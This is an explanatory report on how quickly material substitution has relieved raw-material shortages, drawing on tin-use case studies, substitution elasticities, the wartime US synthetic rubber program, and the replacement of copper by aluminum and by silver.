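# How quickly material substitution can relieve raw-material shortages in technological booms

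## What is material substitution, and how is its speed measured?

Material substitution means meeting the same need with a different material, part or design. Beer packaging is an everyday example. In 1950, American brewers used glass bottles and cans made of tinplate, which is sheet steel with a thin coat of tin. The first aluminum beer can appeared in 1958, but aluminum cans spread only after 1963, when can makers adopted a better way to form the side and base from one piece of metal. Aluminum cans held 41 percent of the packaged beer market by 1977 and about 70 percent by 1985. Makers of tinplate cans meanwhile reduced the tin in a thousand standard cans from 2.77 pounds in 1950 to as little as 0.16 pounds in 1977. These figures come from John Tilton's chapter in *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior* (Nakicenovic and Grübler, 1991).

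Brewers switched to aluminum without a shortage forcing them to, but the pressure to substitute is greater in a technological boom. Demand for a metal or mineral can exceed supply, making it a bottleneck that limits how much of the final product anyone can make. New mines can relieve the shortage, but slowly. Harmon and Blakemore (2026), in *Innovation as resilience*, cite an International Energy Agency estimate that an average of sixteen years passes between the discovery of a deposit and its first production. Substitution can be much faster, but it doesn't always happen.

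The speed of material substitution is now disputed in discussions of artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, to find replacements for scarce minerals so quickly that shortages would hardly slow industrial growth. Whether that is plausible depends on how much of the usual delay comes from research rather than from testing, construction and replacing machines.

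### Kinds of substitution

Thrifting means using less of the scarce material in each unit while keeping the basic design, as the tinplate can makers did. A drop-in substitute can replace another material with little change to the product or the factory. Redesign removes the need for a material by changing the part or the whole system. For instance, some electric motors have no permanent magnets, so they don't need the rare-earth metals that the strongest magnets contain.

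Most people think of substitution as switching to a drop-in substitute, but these have been rare, according to TechConnect World's *Substitutions as an Effective Strategy for Mitigating Supply Chain Risks*. Nearly every replacement sacrifices some performance or durability, or costs more. Thrifting gets less attention than new materials, and Harmon and Blakemore think policymakers underrate it, since a manufacturer can often use less of a metal without renewing its approvals. They judge redesign the slowest route, because engineers choose materials early in a product's development and the choice lasts as long as the product stays on sale. Niron Magnetics, which makes magnets without rare earths, supported their report, so the report's optimism about alternatives calls for some caution. Earlier work on tin also supports the view that deeper changes take longer.

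Tilton (1984), in *Material Substitution*, summarizes case studies of three American industries: drink containers, solder, and the tin chemicals that keep plastic pipe from decomposing when manufacturers heat it. Tilton defined substitution broadly, to include five kinds. The first is replacing one material with another, such as copper pipe with plastic pipe. Manufacturers can also use more labor, capital or energy to save material. For example, soldering a radio by hand takes more work than using a printed circuit board, but less solder. They can accept lower quality, as bottlers did during the Second World War with light bottles that often broke. Consumers can meet the same need with a different product, such as a telephone call instead of a letter. Finally, new technology can let a factory make the same product with less material. Electrolytic plating, which lays tin on steel more thinly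 and evenly than dipping does, produced much of the tin saving in cans.

For each use, the case studies broke tin consumption down into factors that multiply together. For car radiators the breakdown is:

tin used = radiators built × share built of copper and brass × solder per radiator × share of tin in the solder

Aluminum radiators need no solder, and using them lowers the share of radiators built of copper and brass. Joints that need less solder reduce the amount used per radiator, and low-tin alloys reduce the amount of tin in the solder. The same calculation applies to any scarce material in a boom. Growth raises the number of units, and substitution has to reduce the other factors fast enough to offset that growth.

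Over periods of ten years or more, substitution greatly changed tin use in every application the case studies covered, sometimes increasing it. American tin consumption fell from 91,900 metric tons in 1955 to 63,100 in 1978, but the amount used in chemicals rose from 1,900 tons to 7,600, largely because plastic pipe, which usually contained a tin stabilizer, took markets from copper and iron. Tin made up between 18 and 35 percent of the cost of the stabilizer but 1 percent or less of the price of the pipe. Chemical makers therefore cut the tin content of their stabilizers by nearly half, while builders choosing a pipe had no reason to think about tin. A high price gives the strongest incentive to save a material to the firms for which it is a large cost, and those may not be the firms that make the important design decisions.

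Tilton also found that the delay depends on what has to change. If existing equipment can use either material, manufacturers switch almost as soon as the price changes. A type of canning line introduced around 1976 could switch between aluminum and tinplate in four hours, but such flexibility was uncommon. If the technology exists but factories need new or altered equipment, the delay is usually longer than construction time, because managers wait until they are fairly sure the price change will last. If someone has to develop new technology first, the response takes longest and its size is hardest to predict. This kind of response also consistently had the greatest effect on tin use.

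Sudden shortages, which come from wars, strikes, embargoes or surges in demand, rarely last more than three to five years, and Tilton concluded that they usually end before the larger substitutions take effect. Substitution helps far more against the slow depletion of good deposits, which gives long warning. A technological boom resembles both, since it can begin as suddenly as an embargo and, if the technology succeeds, continue for decades. Tilton acknowledged that three industries and one metal are a narrow basis for general rules. Tin users in those decades also mostly faced a rising price rather than a physical cutoff. During military emergencies, the American government restricted tin containers and promoted electrolytic plating and low-tin solder, so substitution can happen faster than it does in ordinary commerce.

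### From shortage to relief

Substitution goes through six stages between the start of a shortage and its end, some of which can overlap: finding a candidate material, developing it, qualifying it, building plants to make it, retooling the factories that use it, and turning over the existing stock.

Finding a candidate takes no time if someone has already invented one. Otherwise, the process has historically been slow. Grübler's *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, reports a typical gap of fifteen to forty years between an invention and its first commercial use, based on an analysis of several hundred major innovations. Part of that gap was probably time spent waiting rather than developing the invention, since many of the inventions met no urgent need. Many candidates also fail. In the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices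 to catch the sparks from wood-burning locomotives, but the problem ended only when railways replaced steam engines with diesel and electric ones.

The timing of several stages of substitution is known for magnet making. In 2010 China, which mined nearly all the world's rare earths, blocked their export after a diplomatic incident with Japan. Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017), in *Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains*, reconstructed the response from 220 recorded events and interviews with sixteen experts. Some magnet makers turned to a process that places dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat, only where the magnet needs it. The basic research, which had taken two to three years, was complete before the crisis, but high production costs had kept the process out of use. Scaling up such a process takes another six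 to 24 months, and the new magnet can then take from several months to five years to reach finished products. After three years the makers had cut dysprosium content by up to half.

Qualification is the testing and approval a new material must pass before customers or regulators accept it. It tends to take longer when a failure would be more dangerous. Industry sources told Sprecher and colleagues that, if no major research remained to be done, makers of consumer goods could replace a component within several months, carmakers in about a year, and aerospace and defense firms in up to five years. Approval often covers more than the material. As Harmon and Blakemore point out, a carmaker that changes the magnet has to revisit the motor and perhaps the rest of the powertrain.

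New plants are hard to finance because investors want signed purchase contracts before they pay for a first factory, and buyers want to see the material perform at commercial scale before they sign. Firms that adopt the material then have to order machines and retrain staff, and they lose some production during the changeover. These costs make them wait for a larger price difference before they switch, and for a larger fall in the original material's price before they switch back.

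Stock turnover is the gradual replacement of equipment already in use. In the United States, cars took about twelve years to replace horses, measured from 10 to 90 percent of the change, and catalytic converters took about as long to spread through the car fleet. Grübler suggests the times are similar because horses and cars both have working lives of ten to twelve years. Turnover can delay relief from a shortage when equipment in use keeps consuming the scarce material, or when factories must replace their own equipment. But cars on the road already have their magnets, so a magnet shortage can end while millions of old cars are still running.

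### Three measures of speed

Time to first commercial use runs from the start of the shortage to the first sale of a product that uses less of the scarce material or none. Time to half of new production is measured from the same start until the substitute accounts for half of newly made units. The third measure is the time until the shortage stops limiting output, whether or not the substitute has taken over the market. These times can differ by decades. The aluminum can was on sale in 1958 but didn't reach half of packaged beer until sometime between 1977 and 1985.

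Growth in market share tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, when the share is one half, and b sets the steepness. Grübler measures speed as the time a process takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, which equals ln(81)/b. Going from 1 to 50 percent takes nearly the same time, ln(99)/b. A substitute that takes 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent will therefore take about 21 years to go from 1 to 50 percent, so a product with 1 percent of the market is still far from relieving a shortage. In two samples of 117 and 265 American cases, the most common durations were between 15 and 30 years, but slow cases raised the average to between 40 and 60. The samples include canals, literacy and infant mortality as well as materials. They consist of innovations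 that succeeded, so they provide little evidence about the chance of failure.

How long a shortage limits output depends mainly on the size of the gap between supply and demand. Sprecher and colleagues estimate that after 2010, substitution removed about 10 percent of demand for the strongest rare-earth magnets each year, while mines outside China added at most about 4 percent of the market a year. Together these closed the gap in about two years, long before substitutes had half the market. The researchers consider their figures accurate only to an order of magnitude.

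In a boom, the gap between demand for a material and its supply can keep widening. Suppose output of the final product grows by 30 percent a year and supply of the material by 5 percent. The amount of material used per unit then has to fall by 19 percent a year, because 1.05/1.30 is about 0.81. Tin per can fell by about 10 percent a year between 1950 and 1977. With a fixed supply of tin, that decline would have let can production grow by about 11 percent a year.

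### What elasticities measure

Economists describe the difficulty of doing without a material with two numbers. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If it has the same value, ε, at every price, then demand follows

Q = A × P^(−ε)

where Q is the quantity, P the price and A a constant that reflects the size of the market. When supply falls from Q₀ to Q₁, the price has to rise until buyers want no more than Q₁:

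P₁/P₀ = (Q₁/Q₀)^(−1/ε)

If supply falls by 10 percent, Q₁/Q₀ is 0.9. An elasticity of 0.1 then multiplies the price by 0.9^(−10), or about 2.9, while an elasticity of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.9^(−2), or about 1.2. When elasticity is low, the price rises steeply as the cut gets larger. A 20 percent cut multiplies the price by about 9.3 at an elasticity of 0.1 and by about 1.6 at 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly users shift between two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is constant, and firms choose the cheapest mix, then

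X₁/X₂ = k × (P₁/P₂)^(−σ)

where X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of the two inputs, P₁ and P₂ their prices, and k a constant. Turning the formula around shows what scarcity does to price. If the supply of the first input halves relative to the second, its relative price rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ). That is 2 when σ is 1, and 4 when σ is 0.5. In the first case users spend the same on the scarce input, relative to the other, as they did before. In the second they spend twice as much and get half the quantity.

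An elasticity below one also puts a ceiling on output. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, the matching production function is

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

With one unit of each input, output Y is 1. Adding more of the second input raises output toward 2 but never beyond it. Only more of the first input or a change in technology can raise that limit. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one or more, there is no such limit. A material is therefore a lasting bottleneck only if σ stays below one no matter how long users have to adapt.

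Both elasticities are lower in the short run than in the long run. A scarce material is a small part of the cost of most products, so a rise in its price barely changes how many cars or pipes people buy, and almost the whole response has to come from substitution. In the short run factories can't change their equipment, and a production line may need its inputs in fixed proportions, which puts σ near zero. With more time firms can change their equipment, and eventually the technology. The economist Eggert, whose remarks the National Academies published, put the short term at one to a few years and the long term at a decade or more. If elasticity rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over that time, a lasting 10 percent cut in supply first raises the price to 2.9 times its old level, but the price then falls to 1.2 times the old level even if no new mine opens.

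Tilton doubted that demand for materials follows these smooth curves over long periods. A price can rise for years with little effect, then reach a level at which an alternative becomes economical, and demand drops sharply. Buyers may not return when the price falls. For example, no one would go back to mechanical calculators even if the metal in them were free. In the tin industries, price affected demand mostly indirectly, by making research on material-saving technology more worthwhile, and Tilton found no stable relation between a rise in price and the number of inventions that followed.

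## How long did synthetic rubber take to relieve the wartime shortage?

In February 1942 Japanese forces took Singapore, and soon afterward they held almost all the plantations that grew rubber for the United States. The country lost 97 percent of its supply, as Field recounts in *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026). About 70 percent of the rubber had gone into tires, and no other available material could replace it there. The government built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, and output caught up with wartime demand in the spring of 1944, a little over two years after Singapore fell. But most products still needed some natural rubber, which stayed scarce until after the war.

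Little of this time went into finding a substitute. The German company IG Farben had developed Buna S, a synthetic rubber good enough for tires, in 1929, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to it. The Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years. American manufacturers hardly used synthetic rubber because it cost more than natural rubber and was lower in quality.

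### From plan to first plant

The Americans called their version of Buna S GR-S, short for government rubber-styrene. Making it takes three kinds of plant. One produces butadiene, a gas, another produces styrene, and a third links their molecules into long chains, using three parts of butadiene to one of styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so the country had little experience of making it and no existing supply to divert.

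Standard Oil began pressing the military for a synthetic rubber program in early 1939. In August 1940 a government committee recommended plants for 100,000 tons a year, at a cost of about $100 million, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. (Tons of rubber here are long tons, of 2,240 pounds.) By November a program based on Standard's design had reached the planning stage. The money had to come from Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Jones asked how much capacity he could get for about $30 million, and the answer was roughly 40,000 tons a year. In February 1941 he cancelled the program, saying that only an "extraordinary emergency" would justify expensive plants. His office claimed that the natural rubber in stock would last three years.

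Jones soon partly relented, and in March he offered to pay for four demonstration plants of 2,500 tons each, with no money for butadiene. In May William Knudsen, who directed war production, got him to return to 40,000 tons. By September work had begun on three plants to combine butadiene with styrene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had started building a plant to make the butadiene.

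Within weeks of Pearl Harbor the government raised its target to 400,000 tons a year, and later settled on about 800,000. Field dates the completion of the first butadiene plant to April 1943, but Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that year that Standard's plant in Baton Rouge had produced its first ton in February. By either date, the first plant came more than two years after the design and fourteen to sixteen months after the attack, and the government had taken about as long to decide to build as construction took.

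In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked three advisers to review the program. Their *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) estimated that an industry of this size would normally take a dozen years to create. The committee judged the chosen processes sound and told the government to stop changing them. Other companies and inventors were offering alternatives, some of them promising, but the committee found none that would yield more rubber in 1943 than the process it would replace. It did recommend adding one process, which would make butadiene in refinery equipment left idle by a fall in gasoline sales.

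The committee expected 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 if builders kept to their schedule. It warned that shortages of construction materials could delay the plants by four months and cut the total to less than 200,000 tons. The plants delivered less than half of the expected 400,000 tons, close to what the committee had warned. In April 1942, the newspaper report *Rubber Shortage* recorded that Jones had promised 300,000 tons of synthetic rubber for 1943. By August 1943, the government's rubber director, William Jeffers, expected 250,000 to 275,000 tons of all synthetic types, according to *Rubber Enough*.

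### Butadiene from alcohol and from petroleum

Butadiene was the bottleneck in 1943. Manufacturers could make it from petroleum, natural gas, or industrial alcohol fermented from grain or molasses. Standard wanted to use isobutylene, a by-product of its refineries. The original program relied entirely on petroleum, but by September 1942 the government had assigned about a third of the planned capacity to alcohol.

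That third produced most of the butadiene. Through June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings, alcohol plants made 321,370 of the 425,360 tons produced, or 76 percent. Four plants using Standard's preferred raw material made 64,570 tons. (Field gives these figures in long tons, though the government usually counted butadiene in short tons of 2,000 pounds. The shares are the same either way.)

The alcohol plants came first mainly because they were simpler. They cost less to build and used fewer of the boilers, pumps, valves and heat exchangers that other war programs needed. Their raw material was also available, since whiskey distilleries could switch quickly to making industrial alcohol. A large alcohol plant in Institute, West Virginia, opened in 1943 on land that had been a swamp a year earlier. All three big alcohol plants started that year, and they produced far more than their rated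 capacity.

The petroleum plants relied on processes that nobody had run at full scale. Their builders also competed with the aviation fuel program for refinery gases. The three largest petroleum plants didn't start until 1944, and they consistently produced less than their rated capacity.

Once the petroleum plants worked, though, they made butadiene much more cheaply than the alcohol plants did, at 10.5 cents a pound in 1945 compared with 41 cents. Petroleum suited a permanent industry but was a poor choice for ending a shortage quickly. Field argues that the program should have used alcohol from the start, and blames Standard's commercial interests for the emphasis on oil.

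The mistake was harder to see in 1940. Even at the start of 1942, nearly all the industrial alcohol for the war effort came from Cuban molasses, and German submarines could sink the ships carrying it. Explosives makers also needed alcohol. Conant and colleagues found that an expected alcohol deficit turned into an apparent surplus only between the fall of 1941 and the spring of 1942. They thought a better-staffed agency might have noticed the change a few months sooner. Starting either kind of plant earlier would probably have mattered more than which kind was chosen.

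### Why natural rubber became the limit again

American consumption of natural and synthetic rubber combined fell by half in 1942 and then recovered. In the table, the consumption figures and the last two stock figures come from Field, the 1941 stock figure is from American Affairs, and the 1942 stock figure is from Time.

| Year | Rubber consumed (long tons) | Natural rubber in stock at year's end (long tons) |
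|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 781,000 | 530,000 |
| 1942 | 394,000 | 443,000 |
| 1943 | 489,000 | 140,000 |
| 1944 | 711,000 | 94,000 |

In 1944 American plants made 770,000 tons of synthetic rubber, more than the country's total consumption of natural and synthetic rubber. But factories couldn't use all of it, so the surplus piled up while stocks of natural rubber shrank.

GR-S could not replace natural rubber in every use because it is less sticky, less pliable, and gives off more heat each time it flexes. Light car tires could be made without natural rubber, but heavy truck and airplane tires, which run hot, often had to be made entirely of it. In those tires the elasticity of substitution between the two rubbers was close to zero, so extra GR-S did not help.

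Government advisers had predicted that natural rubber would make up only about 10 percent of what manufacturers needed. Field puts the share at about 30 percent by the end of the war, while Wilson (1945), in *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs to the War Production Board*, gives 15 percent for 1945. Even 15 percent was hard to supply, because the country imported only 583,000 tons of natural rubber from 1942 to 1945, little more than half of its imports in 1941 alone.

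Blends of natural and synthetic rubber also took longer to mill than natural rubber alone and required up to a third more labor time, though one estimate is as low as 10 percent. From January to August 1944, a shortage of milling capacity limited how much rubber of any kind factories could process. A shortage of workers then limited output for the rest of the year. In early 1945, a shortage of carbon black, a powder that tire makers mix into rubber, forced factories to cut their working week from seven days to six.

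By the end of 1944, the stock of natural rubber had fallen below 100,000 tons, the minimum that Conant and colleagues had considered safe for the start of that year. The War Production Board forecast that natural rubber would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan. Without it, the country could not have made airplane tires.

### Why guayule came too late

Natural rubber could not end the shortage quickly because rubber trees take six or seven years to mature, and a leaf disease had ruined plantations in Brazil. The government hoped for 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 but got only 32,800.

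Guayule, a shrub that grows in Mexico and the American Southwest, offered a better chance. Its rubber can replace plantation rubber in most uses without the extra milling that GR-S required. In 1910 guayule had supplied 19 percent of the raw material for American rubber goods. Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, inspected the industry in 1930 and proposed that the government subsidize 400,000 acres of guayule, enough for about 71,400 tons of rubber a year. Rubber prices collapsed in the Depression, and the plan was never carried out.

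Congress finally funded guayule in March 1942, three weeks after Singapore fell. Workers had to raise the seedlings in a nursery for a year before moving them to the fields. Growers could harvest the shrubs after two years, but got the best yields after four. The Department of Agriculture still hoped for 33,000 short tons by the fall of 1944, a forecast that Conant and colleagues considered too optimistic. Farmers soon wanted to return to more profitable crops, and most of the shrubs were plowed under before they had yielded much rubber.

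Planting 100,000 acres of rubber-producing shrubs a year from 1935 would, by Field's estimate, have produced 428,400 tons of rubber by 1945, about a third of all the synthetic rubber made during the war. That seems agriculturally plausible, because the plant and the extraction process had both worked commercially. But the government would have had to spend money during the Depression to replace a very cheap import. Spending more in 1942 could not make the shrubs grow four years' worth of rubber in one year.

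### Was the program a fast success?

Many accounts treat the synthetic rubber program as a model of speed. American Affairs calls it a triumph of industrial policy, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Flexibility and Failure* (2025) credits it with saving the United States from defeat. Both offer it as a lesson for replacing minerals that China now controls. Wilson, who directed the rubber program at the end of the war, wrote that the stock of natural rubber had given the country two years, during which it created an industry able to make 1.2 million tons annually. He added that, broadly speaking, no military operation had waited for rubber equipment.

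Field disputes this, arguing that the rubber shortage helped make the Allies' original plan to invade France in 1943 nearly impossible. Field assumes that an invasion that year would have required 222,000 tons of extra rubber, the amount by which US consumption rose between 1943 and 1944. Even if the United States had used up all its remaining natural rubber, it would have been about 83,000 tons short.

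That probably overstates the gap, since much of the increase went into car tires. According to Wilson's figures, passenger tire production rose from 7.6 million in 1943 to 18.8 million in 1944. Time reported that 90,000 tons of rubber would make 16 million tires, so the additional 11.2 million would have taken about 63,000 tons. Without them, the gap shrinks to about 20,000 tons. So rubber was a serious obstacle to an earlier invasion but perhaps not a decisive one, and landing craft were also short.

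The two accounts agree on more than their conclusions suggest. American Affairs describes the same hesitation before Pearl Harbor and also says that the war effort would have collapsed without butadiene from alcohol. Field accepts that by March 1942 the country had no alternative to synthetic rubber. They differ mainly over which date to measure from and whether synthetic output is the right thing to measure.

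In 1941 Frank Howard of Standard Oil told officials that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months. The government committed itself to a large program around January 1942, and output caught up with demand 27 to 30 months later, in the second quarter of 1944. The program therefore took about as long as Howard had predicted, or about three and a half years if counted from the design of November 1940.

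Synthetic rubber probably passed half of American consumption around the start of 1944, since manufacturers and exporters still drew about 300,000 tons from natural stocks during 1943. The strictest measure of success is the time until the shortage stopped limiting output. By that measure, the program did not succeed during the war. The government kept its controls on natural rubber even after Japan surrendered.

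### Would a stockpile have cost a third as much?

Field argues that the United States could have avoided the synthetic rubber program by buying more natural rubber before the war. Its plants made about 3 billion pounds (1.34 million tons). The same amount of natural rubber would have cost $600 million at the prewar price of up to 20 cents a pound. Warehousing would have added $180 million, for a total of $780 million. The government spent about $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants and $2 million a day to run them. Two years of operation bring the total to $2.16 billion, so the stockpile would have cost 36 percent as much.

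This comparison counts the full price of the plants as a wartime cost, although they kept producing for years afterward. But even if the plants had been free, running them would have cost $1.46 billion, nearly twice as much as the stockpile.

The price of rubber is a bigger uncertainty. The United States used 591,000 tons in 1939, about half of the world's output, so another 1.34 million tons would have exceeded a year of world production. Field points out that Asian growers had much idle capacity because a cartel was limiting exports. Jones claimed that higher bids would only have led growers to hold rubber back for still higher prices. He was defending his own record, but a purchase of this size could well have raised the price.

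If stockpiling had doubled the price of rubber, the stockpile would have cost $1.38 billion. American factories would also have paid about $350 million a year more for the rubber they used, at the 1941 rate of consumption. After two years the total cost would have been $2.08 billion, and almost all the saving would have disappeared.

Ships were also scarce, and Jones made this worse by refusing to pay for rail transport from San Francisco, which forced ships to carry rubber through the Panama Canal to New York. Stored rubber keeps for only three to five years, while plants can keep producing as long as they have raw materials, and in 1940 nobody knew how long a war would last.

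One third is therefore a best case for replacing the whole program, and a smaller purchase is easier to defend. At Field's prices, another 100,000 tons would have cost about $60 million to buy and store, less than a tenth of what the plants cost to build. It would have had little effect on the world price and would have doubled the stock of natural rubber at the end of 1944, when no amount of GR-S could replace it.

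### How the country coped in the meantime

The quickest relief came from using less rubber. American factories made 50.4 million passenger tires in 1941 and 2.5 million in 1942. The Army cut its requirements for natural rubber by about 45 percent and the Navy by about 35 percent, partly by using less in each article and partly by giving up some rubber articles.

The country's largest reserve of rubber was in the tires of its cars and trucks, which contained about a million tons, more than the government had in its warehouses. Cars were wearing out their tires eight times as fast as drivers could replace them. Conant and colleagues recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which they expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer. They also wanted to reduce average driving to 5,000 miles a year, from 9,000 before the war and 6,700 in 1942. To enforce this, the government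 rationed gasoline nationwide, though most regions had plenty of it. The restrictions kept some workers from getting to their jobs and slowed truck deliveries.

Reclaimed rubber, which factories recover from scrap, helped too. A public collection in June 1942 brought in about 400,000 tons of scrap, enough for some 300,000 tons of reclaimed rubber. But tires made with it lasted less than half as long as tires of new natural rubber. Rationing also reduced the supply of scrap, because drivers no longer threw away tires they could still use.

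Many drivers had their old tires retreaded instead, although only about 60 of every 100 they brought in were sound enough. Some of the new tread was made of Thiokol, a synthetic that lasted about 5,000 miles if the driver stayed below 40 miles an hour. One rubber company developed a "sandal" of asphalt-soaked carpet that fitted over a worn-out tire and lasted 1,000 to 2,000 miles on city streets. The government was still rationing car and truck tires in November 1945, three months after Japan's surrender.

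## How quickly can aluminum replace copper?

Replacing copper with aluminum, its main substitute, doesn't require building a new industry, as replacing natural rubber did in the United States. Smelters already make more than 70 million tonnes of aluminum a year, and power companies have hung aluminum wire since the 1890s. Yet most house wiring, car wiring and motor windings are still copper. In those uses, the wire itself is easy to replace, but adapting the connectors, housings and safety codes has taken years or decades.

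### The same cable in both metals

Aluminum conducts electricity about 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section, and its density is about 30 percent of copper's. An aluminum wire with the same resistance therefore needs about 1.64 times the cross-section (1/0.61) but weighs about half as much (1.64 × 0.30), so one tonne of aluminum can replace about two tonnes of copper.

This example uses one kilometer of cable with a 240-square-millimeter copper conductor, a size that might supply a large building. The prices below are from the London Metal Exchange on December 2, 2026, as listed in a Chinese market report, 东方财富网's *伦敦基本金属涨跌参半，LME期锡涨4.39%* (2026).

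| | Copper | Aluminum of equal resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section | 240 mm² | 393 mm² |
| Diameter, if solid and round | 17.5 mm | 22.4 mm |
| Weight per kilometer | 2,150 kg | 1,060 kg |
| Price per tonne | $12,402.50 | $2,854.50 |
| Metal cost per kilometer | $26,700 | $3,000 |

The copper in a cable costs almost nine times as much as the aluminum that could replace it. If metal were the only cost, buyers would choose aluminum until a tonne of it cost twice as much as a tonne of copper. But companies start to consider a switch only when copper costs 3.5 to 4 times as much per tonne as aluminum, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Factbox-Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium* (2026). At a ratio of 3.5, the copper in a cable already costs seven times as much as the aluminum replacement. The threshold is probably so high because users who could switch cheaply did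 so long ago, and the rest have to change other things too.

Aluminum wiring takes up more space than copper. An aluminum conductor must be thicker to carry the same current, so it needs more insulation, wider conduit and larger terminals. In an electric motor, the windings sit in slots of fixed size, and aluminum wire filling the same slots gives off 64 percent more heat at the same current. The designer has to make the motor bigger or accept less power from it. Chipmakers, who have even less space to work with, switched from aluminum to copper. IBM introduced copper wiring in 1997 because the aluminum lines in chips had become so narrow that their resistance was slowing the chips down.

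Joints cause the most dangerous problems. Aluminum quickly forms a thin, insulating layer of oxide in air. It also creeps, slowly flowing away from the pressure of a screw, and expands about 40 percent more than copper as it warms. Creep and expansion can loosen a joint, which raises its resistance and makes it heat up. The heating and cooling then loosen it further.

Aluminum also corrodes where it touches copper in damp conditions, a problem with the combination more than with aluminum itself. Air conditioners traditionally have copper tubes with aluminum fins, and salt air causes corrosion where they meet. Carrier, an American manufacturer, has used aluminum coils in all its coastal models since 2023 because they resist corrosion better.

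### Overhead power lines

Aluminum's weaknesses matter least on overhead lines. The wires are bare, so they can be thick without needing more insulation, and the open air cools them. Because aluminum is lighter than copper, the wires can also span a greater distance between towers.

Power companies started switching from copper to aluminum almost as soon as the price allowed it. Aluminum was too expensive for power lines until the electrolytic smelting process of 1886 brought its price down from several dollars a pound. By 1899 companies in California and Connecticut were sending power over aluminum lines. In 1900 aluminum cost about 33 cents a pound, roughly twice as much as copper, but a line of equal resistance needed only about half the weight of metal, so the two cost about the same.

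But plain aluminum wire was weak and could break under ice and wind. Around 1908 Alcoa, the main American producer, introduced a cable with aluminum strands wrapped around a steel core. In one common modern size, the core raises the breaking strength from about 13,900 pounds to 31,500 and the weight by less than half. Over the next few decades this cable became standard for long-distance lines. Finding a design that suited nearly all aluminum lines took about ten years from the first ones, and it was done by adding a second cheap metal rather than by improving the aluminum.

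The old copper lines lasted much longer. Energy Queensland, which runs a 210,000-kilometer distribution network in Australia, told Reuters that it has spent many years replacing copper lines with aluminum as they reach the end of their lives. As with the magnets in old cars, this slow turnover does little to prolong a shortage, though removing a line early would yield some scrap copper.

### Silver in the uranium magnets

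The fastest large replacement of copper used silver. In August 1942 Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, asked the Treasury to lend the project 6,000 tons of silver. The project was planning a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, and making their coils from copper would have taken the metal from shells and other munitions. The loan eventually grew to 14,700 short tons.

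Silver could replace copper almost directly. It conducts slightly better than copper but is denser, so 11 tons of silver could replace 10 tons of copper. The loan therefore saved about 13,400 tons of copper. Plants in New Jersey cast the Treasury's bars into billets and formed them into strips, and the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers wound the strips into coils in Milwaukee.

The first magnets started up in November 1943, fifteen months after Nichols's request. Most of that time went into designing and building the plant, which would have taken just as long with copper. The first set of magnets soon failed because dirt and moisture in the cooling oil caused short circuits, a fault in the coils' construction that had little to do with silver.

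No ordinary buyer could have afforded this substitution. At the wartime price of 12 cents a pound, the copper would have cost about $3.2 million, while the silver was worth more than $300 million. The project could afford it because the Treasury lent the silver, and got the last of it back in 1970. The loan saved only around 1 percent of the copper the country used in a year. An existing stock of a better material can relieve a shortage in one urgent use within months, but it can't supply a whole economy.

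### Aluminum wiring in American houses

Copper became expensive in the mid-1960s, partly because of strikes and the Vietnam War, and American builders began using aluminum for the small circuits that supply outlets and lights. To make up for aluminum's lower conductivity, they used wire two gauge numbers thicker, which has about 1.6 times the cross-section. They mostly kept the rest of the system the same, including outlets with screw terminals suited to copper. Builders wired roughly two million homes this way between about 1965 and 1973.

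Aluminum house wiring carried current well enough, but its connections overheated. In 1974 two people died in a house fire in Hampton Bays, New York, which officials traced to an aluminum connection at an outlet. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission investigated and sponsored a national survey, which found that homes with aluminum wire made before 1972 were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have at least one outlet connection in "fire hazard conditions." This meant that the cover plate screws had reached 149°C, the connection gave off sparks, or material around it had charred. Because the survey compared these conditions rather than fires, the difference in the number of actual fires may have been smaller.

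By then the industry had changed its products. Underwriters Laboratories, the main American testing organization for electrical goods, tightened its requirements for wire and outlets in the early 1970s. Manufacturers developed aluminum alloys that creep less and outlets with terminals that hold aluminum more securely. Existing houses were harder to fix. The commission recommended replacing the wiring with copper, or attaching a short piece of copper to the end of every aluminum wire with a crimped connector called COPALUM, which only trained electricians with the maker's tool could install. The commission later also accepted a connector with set screws.

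The switch had been quick because electricians could buy the wire and install it with their usual methods. But faults that develop over years of heating and cooling are easy to miss in a short test, and these appeared only after hundreds of thousands of families had moved into the homes. Electricians now routinely use the improved alloys for the thick cables that bring power into American buildings. For small circuits they went back to copper and still use it, even though American codes allow aluminum for many of them.

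### The price rise of the 2000s

From 2002 to 2011 the average yearly price of copper in London rose from about $1,560 a tonne to about $8,800, mainly because of rapid growth in China. In 2002 a tonne of copper cost only slightly more than a tonne of aluminum. By 2007 it cost 2.7 times as much, and by 2011 about 3.7 times.

The best-known estimates, from surveys for the International Copper Association, are that other materials replaced a few hundred thousand tonnes of copper a year, or very roughly 1 to 2 percent of world consumption. That includes copper replaced by plastic water pipes and optical fiber, so aluminum's share was smaller. Copper producers fund the association and wanted to prevent these losses, so it had a reason to measure them carefully, but it also had a reason to convince buyers that copper was hard to replace.

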